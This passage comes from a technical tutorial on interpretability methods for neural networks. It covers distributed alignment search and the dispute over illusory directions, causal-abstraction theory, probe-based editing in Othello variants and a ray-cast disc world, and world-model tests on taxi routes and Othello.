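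The network does represent p and q separately, but along directions rotated 20° from its neuron axes. Rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20° gives (p, q). If we swap the first rotated coordinate between the inputs and then undo the rotation, the output is True, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. Let V be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap replaces the base activations x_b with

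x′ = x_b + VVᵀ(x_s − x_b),

which takes the part along those directions from the source x_s and leaves the rest alone. With the network frozen, training adjusts V to lower

−Σ log p(A(b ← s) | x′),

so that the network's output after the swap becomes the one the algorithm predicts. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of directions. A later version, Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies to the language model Alpaca, learns the number of directions as well.

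DAS makes a swap like the one Kniazev and Fijalkow made along probe directions in their Sudoku network, but it finds the directions differently. Researchers train a probe on activations and labels, without running the later layers, whereas they train DAS using only the output. For D5 in Othello, DAS would use the C5 opening as the base and a game with White to move and a white disc on D5 as the source. It would then search for directions along which a swap makes B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5 the likely moves. DAS needs no labels for the activations, but it needs an algorithm that gives the right output after every swap.

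On hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer feed-forward networks that solved the task perfectly, even for objects absent from training. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found directions for both "a=b" and "c=d" in the first layer with an IIA of 100%. The best IIA fell to 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third, where the network has presumably already combined the two comparisons. Alignments restricted to whole neurons did not exceed 73%. For the rival algorithm that stores object a, DAS scored between 49% and 55% in every layer. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the training swaps and the best of three runs, but the gap between the algorithms is too wide to be explained by this.

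A perfect score doesn't show that the researchers have named the right concept. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 100%. But within that subspace, they also found the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace stored the two words separately, and BERT compared them later. The same check on the "a=b" subspace did not find the identity of object a (51% IIA), so the equality network had reduced the pair to whether the two objects were equal.

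### A pathway the model does not normally use

Because DAS searches for whatever changes the output, it may find directions that the network doesn't use for the concept. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with three hidden numbers. Its input x gives

h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The signal travels through h₃. Although h₁ varies with the input, it doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is always 0, so it is dormant.

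With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂ and leaves out h₃. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's (1, 0, 1). The new hidden vector is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the source's value, even though the swap didn't change h₃, which normally carries it. The swap took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected h₁ and changed the output through the dormant h₂.

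Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in transformers. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward network has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix compresses to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on anything later, and some of them are likely to vary with whatever concept a researcher is looking for.

They tested this on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this position to avoid repeating it. Copying the position from a sentence that starts "John and Mary" should therefore make the model answer "John". Makelov and colleagues measured how far a swap reduced the gap between the scores for the two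 names:

reduction = 1 − (gap after the swap ÷ gap before).

Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they copied | Reduction in the gap (%) | Predictions flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of feed-forward network 8 | −8 | 0.0 |
| One learned direction in that hidden layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
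| One learned direction in that residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Copying activations along a single direction in the feed-forward network has a sizeable effect, although copying the whole hidden layer has none. Most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that the model cannot use is removed. Overfitting doesn't explain this, since the test sentences had new names, places and wording. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random ones.

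The direction in the residual stream passes the same check. Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that does not affect the three attention heads that mainly use the position. All information reaching later layers at that token goes through the residual stream, so a swap there has fewer ways to bypass the normal route. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject DAS, but argue that an effect on the output is not enough evidence by itself.

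### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They consider these directions facts about how the network distributes information, which a good method ought to find. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-number network, they split the direction of h₃, the normal pathway, into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the remainder alone, the swap from x = 1 to x = 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so h₃ looks like an illusion too.

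This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, but so does the misleading direction, because its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction the output responds to. Without rescaling, both fail. So the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network with either convention. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that it is not artificial in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

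GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and swapping along the direction in its feed-forward network flipped 4.2% of predictions. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. The gap measure can also exaggerate a swap's effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap falls by about 50% but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so three components with this much influence would together change the answer.

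In a larger GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The criticism is more damaging here because they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, which many directions could do.

With such a low flip rate, nobody following the usual practice of reporting IIA would have claimed to find name position in that feed-forward network. But the result of copying the whole hidden layer is hard to explain if the network normally sent the position through that layer, because copying all of it should then have had some effect in the right direction. The two groups also agree about where the position is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in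 the feed-forward network.

### An algorithm for every network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, for all swaps between values that real inputs produce, under five assumptions:

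- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can do all the computing. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input, compute "a=b" and put the answer in one coordinate, with the rest of the information in others. After a swap, the coordinates form a combination that no real input produces. The inverse map can therefore be defined to send this combination to activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to an extreme form of overfitting. The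 theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

The experiments suggest that a complex enough map can often align a network with an algorithm. On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps reproduced the drop in accuracy at the third layer that Geiger and colleagues had found. When the map was a 10-layer invertible network, the drop disappeared and accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. Even for a network with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy.

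The experiments on indirect object identification used four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The models ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model begins to do the task at about training step 3,000, but an 8-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

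Most of these maps also worked on held-out sentences, so an ordinary test set doesn't expose the problem. But accuracy was low on a stricter test set, whose sentences contained only names absent from training.

Limiting the map to linear functions blocks the proof, because a rotation cannot look up an input and compute an answer. In the 410-million model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, which is what one would hope for from a method that detects what the model has learned. This makes IIA informative again, but several problems remain:

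- The restriction assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly. If it doesn't, DAS will miss it, as linear probes missed the black and white discs in Othello.
- Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may be learning part of the task too.
- A wide enough network offers plenty of accidental structure. Geiger and colleagues ran linear DAS on random networks and found nothing in small ones, but accuracy rose above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.
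- The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found are linear.

Sutter and colleagues compare this to the old dispute over how powerful a probe should be, and admit that they can't formally justify leaning towards linear maps. As with probes, it seems sensible to report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, on both trained and untrained networks.

### Swaps outside the normal range

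A swap combines part of one activation vector with the rest of another, and the network may never produce that combination by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof. Suppose all activations for some class of inputs lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

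Grant and colleagues then measured how far three methods move activations in language models from natural ones: adding the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

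Such a shift can be harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which the activations moved, the output doesn't change. The shift is harmful when it activates pathways that are inactive on real inputs. The output may then confirm the researchers' hypothesis for the wrong reason, or the network's behaviour may change in situations they didn't test. Whether a shift matters depends on the claim. A shift that later layers cancel doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it could invalidate a claim about what happens in between.

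Grant and colleagues partly correct this by adding a penalty to DAS training that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering accuracy. On synthetic tasks, applying it only to the directions that matter made swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present this as a first step.

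They also ask researchers to test their interventions in several contexts and report how far each one moves the activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of how two tasks interfere inside one model, does both. Its patch removes the interference by moving the activations to where they would be if the effects of the two tasks simply added up. The study argues that this is the smallest move that answers its question, and repeats the patch at five depths and on three sets of prompts. Some departure from the normal range is unavoidable when the question is about a state the network never reaches.

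Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine the oddity in the GPT-2 results, where one direction did more than the whole layer. They find it in many published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the typical score for DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. To a first approximation, the effect of a swap on the output is

w·(x_s − x_b),

where w records how strongly the output responds to each activation. If we split the activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose w = (1, 1) and the source differs from the base by (3, −2). Copying everything changes the output by 1, copying the first coordinate changes it by 3, and copying the second changes it by −2. A part can therefore beat the whole only if the rest pulls the output back, which doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept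 more cleanly.

The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it selects directions of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested six small models on movie reviews, swapping activations just before the output, and found that DAS changed the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. They confirmed this result across fourteen models. Inside the networks, ordinary DAS also had effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

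By this standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a somewhat inflated effect, 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. IIA can hide such an excess because it measures only whether a prediction flips, not by how much it changes.

### Which method suits which question

Copying a whole component needs no training or hypothesis, so it makes sense to start there and keep the result as a baseline for anything learned later.

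| Question | Method | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the information that separates two inputs pass? | Copy whole components, one layer and position at a time | Copying the entire layer |
| Does a concept that a probe can read control the output? | Edit or swap along the probe's direction | Random directions, and concepts that shouldn't matter |
| Does the network compute a particular variable of a proposed algorithm? | DAS with a linear map | Rival algorithms, the whole-state swap and an untrained network |
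| Might the network hold that variable in a nonlinear form? | DAS with maps of increasing complexity | The same maps on an untrained network, tested on names or objects absent from training |
| Does a swap work through the network's normal pathway? | Remove the disconnected part and repeat the swap | The original swap, and the distance from natural activations |

In a toy model with good labels, editing along a probe's direction often works, as it did for "mine" and "yours" in Othello. DAS is more useful when a probe detects a concept accurately but edits along its direction fail, because DAS can search for another direction that changes the output.

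## Concepts that can be read but not edited

A probe can decode a concept almost perfectly even when edits along its direction have no useful effect on the network's output. To find out when this happens, Brodjian and colleagues (2026 preprint) used the same network design throughout and varied only the world it learned from, using four versions of Othello and a simulated scene of moving discs. The networks differed only in their input and output layers, because some take frames as input and others take moves.

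### Othello with simpler rules

The variants change two rules. One change, "adjacent" placement, lets a player put a disc on any empty square next to one of their own discs, including diagonally, without having to trap any of the opponent's. The other turns off flipping, so a disc keeps its colour for the rest of the game. Each move flips an average of 2.2 discs in standard Othello and 0.27 with adjacent placement.

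If discs are placed by the standard rule but never flipped, each square holds the same colour in every game where it is filled. The four starting discs form a small checkerboard, with colours alternating along each row and column. A player can therefore trap only one opposing disc at a time, and the new disc lands two squares from another of the same colour. Discs on the same diagonal all match, so no disc can be trapped diagonally. Every game therefore fills the same checkerboard in a different order.

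For each test, Brodjian and colleagues took a real game after 20 moves, recoloured one disc, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that were legal before and after the change.

### Three editors and a score

They tried three ways of editing. The linear-probe editor extends the shortest edit along a probe's direction to the whole board at once:

x′ = x + αW⁺(s* − (Wx + b)).

Here Wx + b is the probe's current reading, s* is the target state, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The pseudoinverse converts a desired change in the readings into the smallest change in the activations that produces it. With α = 1, the probe's reading after the edit exactly matches the target. Li and colleagues used the gradient editor with their nonlinear probe.

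The third editor does without a probe. It is a small network g, trained on the same pairs of states and activations but in the opposite direction, and it overwrites the activation vector at one layer:

x′ = g(s*).

Unlike DAS, Brodjian and colleagues' inverse map is never trained on the output that an edit should produce. To check that the map wasn't just reproducing similar training examples, they compared it with the average activations of the ten training states nearest the target. Editing with these averages never worked in any Othello network, and in the disc world it always did worse than the map.

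The Edit Index measures whether the output moves in the right direction:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new).

d_new is the error of the edited prediction, measured against the correct output for the edited state, and d_old is its error against the correct output for the original state. Both errors cover only the part of the output that should change. The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited state and −1 if it still matches the original. With errors of 0.1 and 0.9, it is (0.9 − 0.1)/1, or +0.8.

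An edit could score well on this index while damaging the rest of the output, so a second score, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output. It is 1 if the prediction is perfect, 0 if it is only as good as with no edit, and negative if it is worse than that. Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

The table shows the skill of linear probes and the Edit Index of each editor at its best setting.

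| Game | Probe on raw moves | Probe on trained network | Linear-probe edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The two games with the most accurate probes are the ones in which every edit fails. Neither game involves flipping, so the board can be worked out directly from the list of moves, and a probe relies little, if at all, on the network's computation. In the checkerboard game, even a probe on an untrained network scores a perfect 1.000.

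These results come from one training run per game. Brodjian and colleagues also compared three shorter training runs per game. The Edit Index of the successful editors hardly varied across these runs (standard deviation at most 0.034), but the inverse map's score on the adjacent game without flips varied widely (0.42).

Editing fails in the checkerboard game because the network does not need to represent colour separately from location. It can work out the legal moves from which squares are occupied and whose turn it is. A disc of the wrong colour for its square never occurs in training, and nothing in the data indicates which moves it would allow, so the network had no correct response to learn.

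In the other game without flips, colour does affect which moves are legal, so the failure there is more puzzling, though later tests partly reversed it. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the inverse map only on boards after move 20, it recoloured single discs with an index of +0.86. The map also worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is to move. Edits with probes trained only on move 20 still failed, with a best score of +0.26. The network evidently responds to colour, but no single probe or map fitted to the whole game reliably controlled it.

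The edits do not seem to have failed because the target boards were unreachable. No legal game without flips can produce a board with one disc recoloured, but the boards after move 20 were also unreachable, and the edits worked there. In standard Othello, the linear-probe editor scored +0.84 on unreachable boards and +0.79 on reachable ones.

### Discs seen through a fan of rays

The other world, Rayworld, contains two discs moving in straight lines at constant speed across a flat, trapezoidal field. An observer at a fixed point casts 128 rays into the field. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, 0.4 for one disc and 0.8 for the other, or zero if it hits nothing. A frame is a row of these 128 numbers, and the network predicts the next row. Frames don't record depth directly, but a nearer disc covers more rays. The simulator's state has eight numbers, which give the position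 and velocity of each disc. An edit moves one disc to a new position without changing its velocity.

Linear probes read this state with a skill of 0.85 to 0.91 in the six main versions of this world, which differ in the number of rays, the size of the discs and whether a disc sometimes vanishes for a few frames. But the linear-probe edits scored only −0.10 to +0.21, and the gradient edits scored −0.16 to −0.07. After the edit, the linear probe read the new position exactly, but the predicted frame hardly changed. The inverse map succeeded in all six versions, scoring +0.51 to +0.81.

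Two other versions gave the network more detailed observations. In one, the discs fade smoothly towards their edges, so any small movement alters every ray they touch. In the other, five observers surround the discs. Linear-probe skill rose to 0.96 and 0.98, but no probe edit scored above +0.02, so crude observations don't explain the failed edits. A network that read whole frames as tokens, as Othello-GPT reads moves, showed the same pattern, so the input format isn't responsible either.

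Changing the labels helped, as it did with "mine" and "yours". Brodjian and colleagues replaced exact positions with bins that grouped places where a disc looks the same to the observer. With only five rays and 14 bins, the linear-probe edit reached +0.51 and the gradient edit +0.60. Evenly spaced bins also improved the gradient edit, but less. The probe edits worked best when the labels described what the observer sees, which suggests that the network never forms a more abstract representation of where the discs are.

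The inverse map's success doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though the map takes exact positions as its input. When Brodjian and colleagues passed each layer's activations straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after block 3 and most of it after block 5. The map begins to work at about the same depth. It predicts the activations poorly, accounting for only 32% to 58% of their variance at the layer where it edits best. They propose that the early layers shift the recent frames, the later layers refine a picture of the next one, and the map works by writing an approximation of that partly rendered picture.

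A successful edit with the inverse map g therefore doesn't show that the network keeps track of the discs' positions. A user can control the prediction by specifying those positions, but g itself may turn them into a picture, much as a powerful probe may compute a board.

All these scores are for a single prediction. In a test on 32 cases, an inverse-map edit scored +0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 one step later, because the network read the original frames again. To make the change last, Brodjian and colleagues had to rebuild the earlier frames to match the edit.

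### Where edits work inside the network

The next table shows results for a nonlinear probe and the inverse map at different points in the standard Othello and disc networks. Point 0 is the vector before any block, and point k is the residual stream after block k.

| Point | Othello: probe skill | Othello: Edit Index | Othello: Edit Fidelity | Discs: probe skill | Discs: Edit Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
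| 0 | 0.346 | −0.23 | −1.07 | 0.940 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.810 | −0.20 | −0.99 | 0.965 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.879 | −0.03 | −0.64 | 0.968 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 0.927 | +0.26 | −0.14 | 0.969 | +0.44 |
| 4 | 0.952 | +0.57 | 0.51 | 0.970 | +0.54 |
| 5 | 0.966 | +0.81 | 0.62 | 0.971 | +0.57 |
| 6 | 0.974 | +0.39 | −0.21 | 0.972 | +0.59 |
| 7 | 0.975 | +0.22 | −1.03 | 0.972 | +0.58 |
| 8 | 0.976 | +0.16 | −2.08 | 0.973 | +0.55 |

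In Othello, the inverse map works only at points 4 and 5, and both probe editors work best at point 4. All three fail from point 6 onwards, although the probe keeps improving to the end. Brodjian and colleagues take this to mean that the network compresses the game into a board by about point 5 and then computes the legal moves from it. If a board is written in too early, the blocks that follow are still assembling one from the moves, while a board written in too late lacks the detail that the later blocks have added.

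They tested this by preventing the later blocks from attending to earlier positions. Restricting the last two blocks raised the loss by only 0.013, and restricting the last three raised it by 0.076. Restricting block 5 or an earlier one as well raised it by more than 0.258. So by about point 5, the vector at the current position already contains nearly everything the network needs from the game so far.

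In the disc network, the inverse map's score rises gradually from block to block and stays high through the last one, with no such narrow point. This is what one would expect if each block improves the same representation.

Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, played legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the deepest network. To test edits, they took two possible next moves in a game, changed the activations after one move to match the board after the other, and checked whether the network's scores for the following move changed to match. The edits worked about as well in a network with four layers and one head as in the eight-layer network, but they didn't work in a one-layer network.

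Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the one-layer network doesn't use its linear board representation. But its only layer is also its last, and edits at the last layer fail even in deep networks that do use the board. The edits to the one-layer network may have failed only because no computation remained to turn the new board into legal moves. Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits worked best early in the game, and suggest that the network may rely on simpler statistics later. However, they averaged over only 50 games, and Nanda and colleagues edited boards successfully after move 30.

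### Keeping only what prediction requires

Brodjian and colleagues relate their results to causal states, the smallest summaries of the past that still allow the best possible prediction. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future observations | h, u) = P(future observations | h′, u)

for every sequence u of future inputs. The inputs are things that the network receives but doesn't have to predict, such as where a camera will point next.

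A simulator's state is sufficient for the best prediction because the simulator generates the observations from it. The causal state may be coarser, since some differences between simulator states never affect the observations. Training does not reward a network for keeping those differences. In the checkerboard game, the occupied squares and the player to move are enough for the best prediction, so a disc's colour adds no information beyond its location. In standard Othello, by contrast, flips keep changing the colours, and the colours determine the legal moves. Few summaries simpler than the board would predict equally well, so Brodjian and colleagues expect the causal state to be close to the board.

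They expect the causal state in the disc world to be coarser than the simulator's state, because a network only has to distinguish arrangements that will look different. If so, requiring the network to prepare for more possible futures should make its representation more like the simulator's. To test this, they rendered each frame from a new viewpoint and withheld that viewpoint until after the network had processed the previous frame. The step that predicted the new frame could read only the activations from the previous frame, so those activations had to contain the information needed to predict the frame from any viewpoint.

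With eight rays, the linear-probe edit's score rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and the gradient edit's from −0.07 to +0.42. When the predicting step had access to the whole history, the two edits scored −0.79 and −0.61. This fits the theory, since a network that can still access the history after it receives the viewpoint does not need to compute a summary beforehand. With 128 rays the improvement was smaller, and the linear-probe edit reached only +0.20, well below the threshold for success.

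The experiment supports the prediction but changes two things at once. The viewpoint is unknown, and the network has to pass everything through a single set of activations. Testing a network with the same limit on attention but a fixed viewpoint would show how much of the gain comes from that limit alone.

The version with five observers is harder to explain. Five views determine the discs' positions closely, so the causal state should be nearly as detailed as the simulator's state, yet probe edits failed. Brodjian and colleagues reply that the viewpoints never change, so the network still doesn't have to handle an unknown one. That is plausible, but it concerns how the network stores positions as well as which positions it must distinguish. The definition of a causal state covers only the distinctions, so a network could keep every distinction the simulator makes and still store them as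 a picture.

### A trait that the network uses but an edit disturbs

Baldwin simulated Othello players who favoured one corner of the board. They chose the legal square closest to that corner 80% of the time and moved at random otherwise. A probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. The network clearly used the preference, because its predictions favoured the player's preferred corner. But even with repeated activation edits at several layers, Baldwin couldn't fully switch the preference to the opposite corner.

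Part of the problem was that a player's preferred corner can be predicted from the board, because players tend to accumulate discs in the corner they prefer. Baldwin trained the same kind of probe on a network that had seen only random games, and the probe still reached 93% accuracy, so most of the accuracy didn't require any special representation of the player. Editing along the probe's direction immediately disturbed the board state that the board probes read, and later layers gradually restored it. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network mixes the player's preference with the board state or the probe had failed to separate them.

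A similar mixture can occur in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's activations into features, then separates the features that only the probe uses from those that also affect the model's output. Removing the shared features changed the model's answers substantially more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. If a probe's direction consists mostly of probe-only features, pushing activations along it may have little effect even though the model uses the concept.

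### Checking whether an edit did what it should

Before concluding anything from an edit, it helps to know whether it changed the concept and left others alone. The probe that guided the edit can't judge this, because the edit was designed to change its reading. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, therefore train separate validation probes on different data. With distances between probability distributions scaled to run from 0 to 1, they define

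completeness = 1 − distance(validation probe's reading after the edit, target reading)

selectivity = 1 − distance(reading of another concept after the edit, its reading before) ÷ largest possible distance

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity ÷ (completeness + selectivity).

This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's, which compares a real task with a control task. Making no edit would be perfectly selective but not at all complete, so its reliability would be close to zero.

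An earlier version of the paper, Canby and colleagues (2024), gives detailed results for BERT. BERT had to choose the right verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". An edit should change whether the subject, "boy", counts as singular or plural without affecting "keys". The scores at the last layer were as follows.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
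| Linear edit to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best gradient edit through a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative null-space projection (removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The linear edit and the removal used the same classifiers, so better probes don't explain the gap in their results. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because no real sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so a validation probe is never trained on activations that lack it.

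The earlier version found linear edits more reliable in the last three layers and gradient edits more reliable in the first nine, while the published version found nonlinear edits almost always more reliable. Both found that every method trades completeness against selectivity, and that more complete and reliable edits have a greater effect on the model's output. An edit may therefore have no effect because it was incomplete or unreliable. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to larger language models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

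### What a failed edit proves

A failed edit shows that a particular editor doesn't control the output as intended at the layers and strengths tested. The network may still use the concept. Baldwin's network used the preference he couldn't reverse, and Brodjian and colleagues could edit the adjacent game without flips once they trained their map on a single move.

One way to narrow down why an edit failed is to run the unedited network on a real input in which the concept has changed and check whether the probe still reads it correctly. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a probe strongly decodable only if it works on such inputs without retraining. If a red mug was the only target in training, a probe for the position of the robot's target might have learned to locate the mug instead. If the target changes and the probe still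 points to the mug, a failed edit along the probe's direction is not evidence about how the model represents the target.

Researchers can also copy the activations from that run. When Brodjian and colleagues did this in the standard disc world, the score reached +0.91. Some activations therefore do produce the right frame, and the edits failed because of the directions the probes supplied. If copying failed at every layer, that would be much stronger evidence that the activations at that position don't carry the concept to the output, although the network could still read it from earlier positions.

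This test is impossible in the checkerboard game because no legal game puts a disc of the wrong colour on any square. The main reason to think the network doesn't represent colour separately is that the rules make such a representation unnecessary. The failed edits are consistent with that argument but would be weak evidence on their own.

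## Testing whether the concepts found add up to a world model

Probes and edits can show that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it, but not that the network follows the rules in every game. Probe accuracy and edit errors are averages over sampled positions, so they can look good even if the network goes wrong in rare kinds of position. Even with a perfect internal board, the network could still combine the squares incorrectly and get the legal moves wrong.

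A high rate of legal moves doesn't guarantee a world model either. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its prediction is legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history has captured the whole game correctly, but near-perfect next-token prediction is much weaker evidence of this.

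### Same state, same future

Their tests apply to any world with a finite number of states in which the current state and the next token determine the new state. Board games and street maps both qualify. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two states in the simplest description of such a world, some continuation (a sequence of tokens) is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be many tokens long, so a test of only the next token can miss the difference.

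This suggests two requirements. If two histories lead to the same state, a model should accept the same continuations after both, which Vafa and colleagues call compression. If two histories lead to different states, the model should accept some continuations after one and not the other, which they call distinction.

A smaller Connect-4 shows how the scores work. Suppose there are two columns, L and R, each three discs high. The histories LR and RL both leave one disc in each column, so they must allow the same continuations. LL leaves two discs in the left column. After both LL and LR, the next disc can go in either column, so the next move alone doesn't distinguish the two histories. But RRR is legal after LL and illegal after LR, because LR has already put a disc in the right column. The same is true of LRRR, RLRR and RRLR. These four continuations, each of which becomes illegal after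 LR only at its last move, form the boundary between the two states.

Now suppose a model accepts everything that is legal after LL. After LR it correctly rejects RRR, wrongly rejects RL, and accepts everything else. Its own boundary consists of RRR and RL. Vafa and colleagues calculate

recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second

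precision = share of the model's boundary that really separates the two states.

The model gets RRR right and also rejects RLRR after LR, because RLRR starts with RL. It misses the other two, so its recall is 2/4. Its precision is 1/2 because RL is legal after both histories.

In the compression test, the true boundary is empty, so a pair of histories scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. A model that accepts every move after every history gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0, so both measures are needed.

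A trained model gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted if its probability exceeds 0.01. They also can't check every continuation, so to test compression they sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model accepts each of them after the other history.

### Taxi routes and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues based their main experiment on taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives a starting point, a destination and then a compass direction for every step. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

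All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal, and a linear probe found the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

The table gives their results on the new tests, along with those of the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained. The last column shows the share of routes or games that each model still completed legally in a detour test, where each step had a 10% chance of replacing the model's own choice with a random legal one.

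| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

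Without detours, every model in the table completed at least 96% of its routes or games legally. When detours replaced 1% of steps, the shortest-route model's rate fell from 99% to 69%.

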